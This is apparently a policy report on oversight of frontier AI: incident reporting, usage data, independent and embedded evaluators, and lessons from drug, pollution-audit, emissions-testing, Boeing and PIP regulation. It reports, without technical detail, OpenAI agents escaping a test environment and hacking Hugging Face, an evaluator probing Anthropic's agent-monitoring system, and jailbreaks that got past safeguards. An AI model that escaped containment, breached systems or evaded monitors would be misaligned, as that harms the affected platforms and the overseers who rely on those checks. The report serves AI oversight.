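Usage data would solve only part of the problem. Reports per million uses fall by only 20%, from 0.5 to 0.4, because people have become better at reporting. A developer that speeds up its reporting, as OpenAI did, could look more dangerous than a rival that hardly looks for incidents. Regulators should therefore avoid penalising developers for the number of reports alone.

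Severe incidents are also more likely to be reported. A break-in at a well-known company attracts reporters and lawyers, while a thousand small invoice errors may attract no attention. Reports therefore show what can go wrong but are a poor guide to how often it does. Public databases further distort the picture by counting news coverage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor with at least three entries that stem from the Hugging Face break-in. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) and OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) describe the same event a week apart. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) covers the two-week pause in development that followed.

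Two independent searches can be used to roughly estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose a developer finds 60 incidents and outside researchers find 40, with 12 on both lists. The researchers found 12 of the developer's 60, or 20%. If their 40 are also 20% of all incidents, the total is about 200, and about 112 are on neither list. This probably underestimates the total, because conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both lists. Third-party evaluators could make the estimate more reliable by checking a random sample of the developer's internal logs, though at four incidents per million uses they would need automated tools to search millions of records.

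### What medicines regulators have learned

Medicines regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades. Trials before approval are too small to find every rare side effect, so doctors, patients and companies report suspected ones afterwards. American law gives drug companies 15 days to report side effects that are serious and unexpected, and California's general deadline for reporting AI incidents is also 15 days.

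Most drug side effects are never reported to the regulator. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that, in the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. A campaign that raised reporting from 6% to 12% would therefore double the number of reports without any change in harm. In some settings, severe cases were more likely to be reported. Among general practice studies that made the comparison, the median share unreported was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones.

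These systems are still useful because regulators treat reports as leads to investigate. A common method compares the mix of reports for one drug with the mix for others, so regulators don't need to know how many people took each drug. The method can easily be applied to foundation models. Suppose one model has 200 incident reports, 40 of them about agents deleting files, while all other models together have 1,000 reports, 50 of them about deleted files. Deleted files account for 20% of the first model's reports and 5% of the others', a fourfold difference. Testers should look into this, but it doesn't prove that the first model is worse, because a single news story could have prompted its users to report deleted files.

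The US Food and Drug Administration measures actual rates of side effects through a system called Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their own records, run the agency's queries on them and return summary results. The agency can then compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who didn't. AI regulators could send queries to model hosts in the same way.

Incident reporting is probably harder for AI than for drugs. A patient usually knows which drug they took, but a rejected job applicant may not know that a model read their application. An AI service may also change from month to month, while a pill keeps the same ingredients, so an incident report has to give the exact model snapshot, the tools and the date.

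### Privacy and confidentiality

People tell chatbots about their health, their finances and their colleagues, and may not want a government to read any of it. Stein and colleagues regard chat logs as the most privacy-sensitive data they discuss. Researchers can ask users for consent, as the WildChat project did to collect about one million ChatGPT conversations. But people who know that researchers will read their messages may behave differently, and anyone planning a crime is unlikely to volunteer.

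Automated summaries avoid some of that bias. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system in which a model summarises each conversation without identifying details. The system then groups similar summaries and drops groups that are too small. Analysts see only descriptions of the remaining groups. This protects users reasonably well and shows broad patterns, but dropping small groups could hide a rare and dangerous use. Developers therefore also need targeted searches for serious misuse, with strict limits on who can read the results.

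Companies object that usage figures reveal where they are growing and which markets they have neglected. A regulator could collect exact figures but publish only industry totals, or publish after a delay. If incident details could help attackers, the regulator could warn affected companies first and publish those details once the companies have fixed the flaw.

Confidentiality also encourages companies to report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and under the EU's template, filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. But Stein and colleagues warn that commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety when governments promised companies complete confidentiality. California's yearly summaries are a sensible compromise if they include enough detail, such as the type of incident and how long the developer took to notice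 it. If very few companies file reports, though, even an anonymous summary may identify them.

None of these designs works well for models with published weights. Anyone with suitable computers can run such a model privately, so no single host can count all its uses or search all its logs. Regulators would have to rely on surveys, reports from victims and data from the larger hosts. They would know least about users trying to avoid attention.

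## Case reports: what outside evaluators saw, found and changed

Most incident reports and usage data reach a regulator through the developer. Outside evaluators can gather evidence themselves, but usually only from what the developer agrees to show them. In 2026 a few evaluators saw much more than before, including internal records and test scores for unreleased models.

### What each level of access can show

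An evaluator with an ordinary customer account can show that a service does something dangerous. But if the service refuses or fails, the evaluator often can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter blocked the answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, each of which can make their results less reliable. The EU Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice, so they propose three levels, from black-box (AL1) to white-box (AL3) access.

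Even with white-box access to a model, an evaluator learns little about the company that runs it. When a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert in June 2026, staff let the evaluation continue. No test of the model could have shown that decision. An evaluator would have needed to see the alert log and talk to the people who read it.

| What the evaluator can use | What it can establish | What it still takes on trust |
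|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The service does something dangerous, or its safeguards fail | Which snapshot answered, and what the model could do without safeguards |
| A version without refusals, and permission to train it further | A better estimate of the most the model can do | That the developer supplied the right snapshot |
| The model's internal workings | Signs that the model recognises a test or holds back | How the company uses the model |
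| Internal records, systems and staff | Whether safeguards and procedures work as the company describes | That the records are complete |

Embedded evaluators can combine all four. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving them the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, usually in the developer's offices. They can then ask the engineer responsible in person about anything surprising. Developers worry that evaluators will come across trade secrets or embarrassing mistakes, and hosting them takes staff time.

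### How far to rely on a finding

If outsiders are to play a bigger role, they need a common way to state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers one. It defines frontier AI auditing as a rigorous outside check of whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its systems and conduct meet the standards that apply. The auditors need "deep, secure access to non-public information", so a benchmark run through a customer account doesn't qualify, however carefully someone does it. An audit also covers the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes decisions about safety.

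Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is the best that anyone did when they wrote in January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the baseline for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, so they depend less on the company's word and can assess the company as a whole. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
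- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

At the levels available today, a company determined to deceive its auditors might succeed. Audits protect better against honest mistakes and wishful thinking, which may well be more common.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when one of them fails, because it could become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and leave fast-changing matters to automated monitoring. This is a good way to handle outdated results, but outsiders still can't see many of the changes that should make a finding lapse.

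Brundage and several of his co-authors have an interest in the proposal. He runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on such audits, and they work for evaluators that could carry them out. Government testers are more modest about what testing can currently do. The AI Security Institute describes its results as a snapshot and says the science is too young for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

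### Who controls the test

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* distinguishes two kinds of authority, and evaluators can have either without the other. Design authority means deciding what to test and how. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test depends on.

In 2025, government testing institutes ran a joint exercise led by Singapore and Britain. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of Kenya running a model. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed. A regulator that does this can produce scores but may not be able to tell whether the test was the right one.

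The paper also examined 12 African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed their own tests but depended on someone else's infrastructure were at most partly independent. The sample is small and comes from public documents, which may leave out some of what people did, but the same reasoning applies to well-funded evaluators. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can pay its own staff, but it can't buy access to a developer's unreleased models unless the developer agrees. METR also gives technical help to the European AI Office, so a developer that denied METR access could weaken a regulator's source of advice.

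The same few evaluators appear repeatedly. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves, and others did the remaining 166 or so. A few funders paid for much of the outside work, and some evaluators received money from developers they helped evaluate.

### Standards for independence

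The evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations. In December 2025 the forum published a standard called AEF-1. Under the standard, evaluators must at least be able to put their own questions to the model, and ideally can examine its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over what they test, how they test it and how they present the results.

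In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers called for embedded evaluators. The Forum responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which had more than 100 signatories at first and more than 200 later, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions:

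- Evaluators are independent of the developer. It doesn't own or govern them, they do no other significant business with it, and their pay doesn't depend on what they find.
- Each developer embeds several organisations with different views and expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the developer's board.
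- Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding is secure enough to survive one.
- Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own senior risk assessors, apart from customers' sensitive data.

The condition on publication includes an exception that lets developers redact material for a limited time to protect critical interests in intellectual property, security, privacy or public safety. Almost anything informative about how a company trains its models could count as intellectual property, so a developer could meet the condition and still remove most of the evidence.

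Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the Forum's members are too close to the industry to call themselves independent. Many share funders and board members, and the head of one used to advise OpenAI. A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), lists gaps in AEF-1. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating a large salary with a developer while writing a report on that developer. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose if a competitor owns part of them, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them.

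Most of these gaps would be easy to close. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing. The influence of future access is harder to deal with, because disclosure rules can't stop evaluators from hoping to be invited back. A legal right of access would remove most of that pressure.

Shared beliefs raise a separate concern from money. Bak-Coleman regards claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as crank claims, and many of the Forum's members grew out of a movement that takes such risks seriously. A finding that AI is advancing alarmingly fast may be unwelcome to a developer, but it wouldn't reassure someone who suspects the evaluators expected it. Embedding several organisations with different views would address this better than stricter rules about money.

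### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most extensive case so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's next models. The work lasted from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

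METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw training metrics, computing power figures, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), so they had to rely heavily on Anthropic's own measurements.

METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or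 because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The range affects how often a regulator would need to test. Suppose it had chosen quarterly tests to suit the earlier rate of progress. To keep the same amount of progress between tests, it would now have to test Anthropic's models every six or seven weeks if the rate had doubled, or about every nine weeks if the rate had risen by a factor of 1.4.

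METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller for messier work.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. Scores for internal models make that argument much harder to maintain. A regulator that tracks only products on sale could therefore notice an acceleration months late.

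### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

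That reason deserves some weight, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the problem under investigation. But readers couldn't check the conclusion. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Redactions don't always remove important information. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI and examined five redactions one by one. It judged that disclosing any of them would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk. In November, the redactions covered the core of the evidence. Both reports disclosed that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers need the details to judge how much they matter.

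As a compromise between publishing everything and trusting the evaluator, a public body could read the full version and say whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The AI Office could try to get the full version through a formal request for information, and Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to demand it.

### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR had also seen both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public version as saying that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. Readers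 of the public version would have thought Anthropic was more certain than it was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that METR's work may have contributed, but Anthropic's stated reasons don't show whether it did.

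METR had already been critical in May, when it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report also relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, such as internal tests and monitoring.

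Three months after that criticism, Anthropic gave METR access for the 11-week assessment. An evaluator can evidently publish an unfavourable review and still be invited back, at least by Anthropic. One case can't show how often evaluators soften a report to keep their access.

In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its results, and that SecureBio and Accenture are also working as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

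### Shorter visits

Other embedded work has been much smaller. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In a separate review, METR found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI later widened the monitoring's coverage.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face, investigating how the agents had behaved. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. If a company hosted evaluators permanently, it would not have to negotiate access during a crisis, and the evaluators would already know its systems.

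Even the 11-week assessment, done by two and a half people, took only about 28 person-weeks. The earlier estimate allowed 72 for one deep assessment of a single risk.

Evaluators can also compare companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence about whether the companies could control their own agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved what non-public evidence METR could publish, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. This probably helped persuade four rivals to take part. But when evidence about one company is missing, the public can't tell whether there was no problem to report or the company chose not to approve publication.

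OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. A contract can grant less than a company voluntarily promised, and outsiders can judge this only if the parties publish the terms.

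### Government tests before release

The AI Security Institute's early access was limited. Google DeepMind shared Gemini 1.5 Pro with outside testers before release, apparently including the institute. The testers received only a version trained to refuse dangerous requests, and they could not train it further.

Later in 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had a limited period to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its biological, hacking and software skills, and its safeguards. Publicly known jailbreaks usually got past the safeguards they tested. They gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published a joint report about a month after it.

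It is unclear what that test changed, but continued testing did have an effect. In September 2025 Anthropic credited the two institutes with finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of dangerous request, and said the discovery had led it to restructure its safeguards. Few public accounts connect an outside finding so clearly to a specific fix.

Testing before release lets a developer fix a problem before anyone can exploit it. But evaluators have limited time before the launch date, and the model may change after they finish. The AI Security Institute therefore also tests models after release.

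### Keeping the questions secret

An evaluator who tests a model through its developer's service has to send the developer the test questions, which could then end up in the training data of later models. Giving the evaluator the model's weights would avoid this, but developers almost never do that because a leak would be disastrous for them.

In August 2026 AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google never saw, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Hardware certified which software was running, so AVERI could check that the system handled its prompts as agreed, while Google could hide agreed portions of its code. The joint technical report, whose 30 authors include Andrew Trask of the non-profit OpenMined, acknowledges that the pilot could not verify everything, so AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the arrangement.

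This was a limited trial, but the method could be especially useful for re-assessment. A regulator that keeps its questions secret can reuse them on each new snapshot and compare the scores. Certified hardware could also supply part of the missing chain of custody.

### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

These cases are a small and probably flattering sample, since companies that invite evaluators in may be more willing to listen. Stephen Casper and three colleagues studied a wider sample in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

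The researchers then narrowed the list to 211 adverse findings. They classed a finding as adverse if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. They had also set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 of the 211 met them.

For each of the 179 findings, they looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company. It had to be a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. They found no such response to 154 findings (86.0%).

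The percentages in the study have different denominators:

| Question | Findings considered | Yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the finding adverse? | 1,120 | 211 | 18.8% |
| Did it meet the significant-risk criteria? | 211 | 179 | 84.8% |
| Did the company document a specific, proportionate response? | 179 | 25 | 14.0% |
| Did the researchers document any policy uptake? | 211 | 40 | 19.0% |
| Did it lead to binding action? | 211 | 1 | 0.5% |

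The 154 findings are about 14% of all 1,120, and most of the others did not call for a response from a particular company, so it would be wrong to say that companies ignored 86% of what evaluators told them. The researchers looked for policy uptake across all 211 adverse findings, and 39 of the 40 cases of uptake involved nothing binding, so the table does not show that policymakers respond more often than companies.

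The definition of a response is justifiably strict, since nobody can check whether a company did anything if it says only that it takes safety seriously. But a company that fixed a flaw privately, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, also counts as not having responded. The same seems to be true of a company that investigated a finding and had good grounds for rejecting it. Even successful testing before release could look like a failure if the developer fixed the problem before launch and never mentioned who found it.

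The study therefore measures public accountability, and the true rate of repair could be much higher. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179, or 57%. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share. Companies had also had little time to respond to some of the newest findings, since the study came out less than four months after the period it covered.

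The 25 documented responses may not all have fixed the problems, since a new safeguard might not work or might stop working after the next update. The count also can't include findings that evaluators reported only in private, such as those in METR's reports to the four companies.

Still, this result is serious for a regulator that hopes to rely on third-party evaluators. Evaluators produced more than two hundred adverse findings in three and a half years, and in most of the significant cases the public can't tell what happened next. Hardly any of the findings led a government to require anything. The count of one binding action is less ambiguous than the company figures, because binding government action is usually public.

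### From a finding to a repair

Most of what is missing would take little work compared with the evaluations themselves. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a company document what it did about each finding and why, and send this to both the evaluator and the body that oversees evaluators. The evaluator would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and check that the fix had not broken something else. The company and the oversight body would see the full report. The public would get a statement of what the evaluation covered, the overall result and its limits.

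*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that each developer make one senior employee accountable for responding to evaluators, and publish which of their recommendations it will adopt and how. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the developer's board, and to a government body if the board failed to act. Government involvement matters because the board answers to the company, for which a launch may be worth billions.

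Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little, despite the access they give evaluators, if their findings carry little weight in decisions. It proposes organising them around the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. A disproved claim is harder to ignore than a general recommendation, especially if the developer has made that claim to a regulator.

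Regulators with legal powers could start by following up on existing findings. The EU AI Office has already asked developers what they do with outside safety advice. It could select those of the 154 findings that concern models on sale in Europe and ask each developer whether it had fixed the problem, when, and in which snapshot. It could keep the technical details confidential and publish only how many findings each developer had fixed, disputed or left open.

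## Evidence from other industries on third-party inspection

Outside evaluation of foundation models is too new to show which rules keep evaluators honest, but other industries have relied on private inspectors for decades. Researchers tested such rules in a randomised experiment in India. They changed who chose, paid and checked the pollution auditors at several hundred factories, then measured the factories' pollution themselves.

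### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to commission an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who took pollution readings on three visits and reported them to the state's pollution control board. The rules included protections that people now propose for AI evaluators. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, had to have its teams recertified every two years, and could lose its licence for false reports.

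These protections didn't work. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors were presumably making up some of their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to try a different system on 473 plants in Gujarat's two largest cities. They picked 233 of the plants at random and made four changes there in 2009 and 2010:

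1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

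The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers re-checked some of those too. Auditors had reported that 93% of the plants met the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% of the re-checks exceeded it. For 73% of the plants, auditors had reported a reading just below the limit, which looks believable and attracts no attention. Only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range.

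Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It also made a passing reading much more reliable. Under the old system, auditors passed about 85 of every 100 readings when only 56 should have passed, so about a third of the passes were false. Under the new system, they passed 67 when about 62 should have passed, so roughly one pass in twelve was false.

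Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen or paid them. The improvement therefore came mainly from incentives rather than from finding more honest firms. For the dispute over whether AI evaluators are too close to the industry, this suggests that the terms on which evaluators work may matter more than who they are.

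Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that drop, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, gives the reduction as 28%, but the original paper doesn't express it as a percentage.

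Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The worst polluters probably cut the most because an honest report was more likely to bring them a severe penalty. The board ordered or threatened closure in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants slightly over a limit, but in more than 70% of those against plants at over ten times the limit.

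The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus mattered, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, after falling for a year. The new system also did nothing about plants that avoided audits altogether, and about three in ten filed no report in a given year under either system. Two years may be too short to see whether plants find ways around the rules, such as by bribing the re-checkers.

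### What Gujarat kept

The board approved the reforms in 2012 but needed a court's permission. It began assigning auditors at random, for fixed fees, in 2015. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the board still hadn't introduced on-site re-checks by 2019, and its officials were reading the audit reports instead. Two other states studied the scheme but continued to let plants certify their own compliance.

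India's national environmental audit rules have been in force since August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a guide for exam candidates, says the rules assign auditors at random.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the four changes support one another. Without the re-checks, a plant can pay its assigned auditor on the side for a good report, and the auditor can keep the higher fee without doing more work. The pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose for AI evaluators would have the same weakness if nobody repeated any of the evaluators' tests.

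### More inspections or better-chosen ones

More frequent inspections raised compliance only slightly in an experiment in India. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment, which doubled the rate of government inspections at one group of plants and required inspectors to make the extra visits at random.

The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves. When free to choose, inspectors visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit the plants they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers estimate that visits chosen this way reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, though this estimate comes from simulations based on the experiment, not a direct comparison. The inspectors also had poor information about pollution, so better monitoring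 could have improved their choices.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a study of the US workplace safety regulator, found that random inspections led to 9% fewer serious injuries and illnesses over the next five years. It estimated that inspections could prevent 66% more injuries at no extra cost if an algorithm chose the workplaces where they would help most.

Random selection therefore works well for assigning auditors but often poorly for deciding whom to inspect. An AI regulator with enough staff for 12 deep assessments a year should use most of them on models where there is a reason to look, such as a jump in scores, a cluster of incident reports or an unexplained change in responses to repeated probes. It should still pick one or two models at random, to find what its usual signals miss and to stop developers from learning how to avoid attention.

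### Garages that compete on leniency

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of a test. Drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 to see whether garages with more competitors nearby were more lenient.

Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles of a garage raised the share of cars that passed inspection by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, that is equivalent to passing about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The effect was slightly larger after the researchers adjusted for differences in age, mileage, make and model. Newly opened garages responded more strongly to competition than established ones.

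This evidence is observational, and crowded areas could differ from quiet ones in other ways. But garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Garages that served the public also had a clear commercial motive for leniency, because drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year. Those drivers took their repair business elsewhere, which was worth far more than the $11 or $27 test fee.

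Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to compete without lowering the public standard. New York's inspection garages also had a common standard, but their price was fixed, so leniency was one of the few things they could compete on. The state did monitor the garages, carrying out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010 and revoking 66 licences.

AI evaluators have fewer competitors than vehicle inspection garages in Manhattan, which should reduce the pressure to please clients. But a small evaluator may be less able than a garage to afford the loss of a single client, because that client could be a frontier developer. A fixed fee would not remove the pressure if developers could still choose their evaluators.

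### Boeing and PIP

Investigators have studied two failures of delegated oversight in detail. In both, the product that reached the public differed from the version that regulators or their delegates had assessed.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

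In 2016, during certification, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could act at low speeds and move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but that key certification engineers did not. A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

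The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that the FAA's delegation of certification work to Boeing employees created conflicts of interest, and that the agency's oversight had been badly inadequate. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. But earlier in 2020, an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary had judged the delegation system effective overall. US airlines had a very good safety record while the FAA relied on delegation, so the 737 MAX crashes are better evidence against weak supervision than against delegation in general.

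Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants. EU law required the company to have its quality system assessed by a notified body, a private organisation that a national government designates for such work. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, to do the assessment.

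TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. It announced every visit in advance and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP hid the industrial silicone from the inspectors. Purchase records might have exposed the fraud, because a company that buys too little approved gel for the implants it sells must be using something else. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine such records, but they had to act on evidence that a product might break the rules.

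The French medicines regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory because post-sale surveillance had shown a rise in reports of ruptured implants. TÜV Rheinland had made eight routine visits without finding a reason to investigate. EU law now requires notified bodies to make surprise visits to such manufacturers at least once every five years.

| | Boeing 737 MAX | PIP implants |
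|---|---|---|
| Who chose and paid the inspectors | Boeing, under procedures the FAA had approved | PIP |
| What they could see | Engineering work from inside the company | What PIP showed them on announced visits |
| Who checked them | An FAA office with fewer than 50 staff, for about 1,500 delegated employees | The German authorities that had designated TÜV Rheinland |
| What got through | A more powerful version of MCAS | Industrial silicone |

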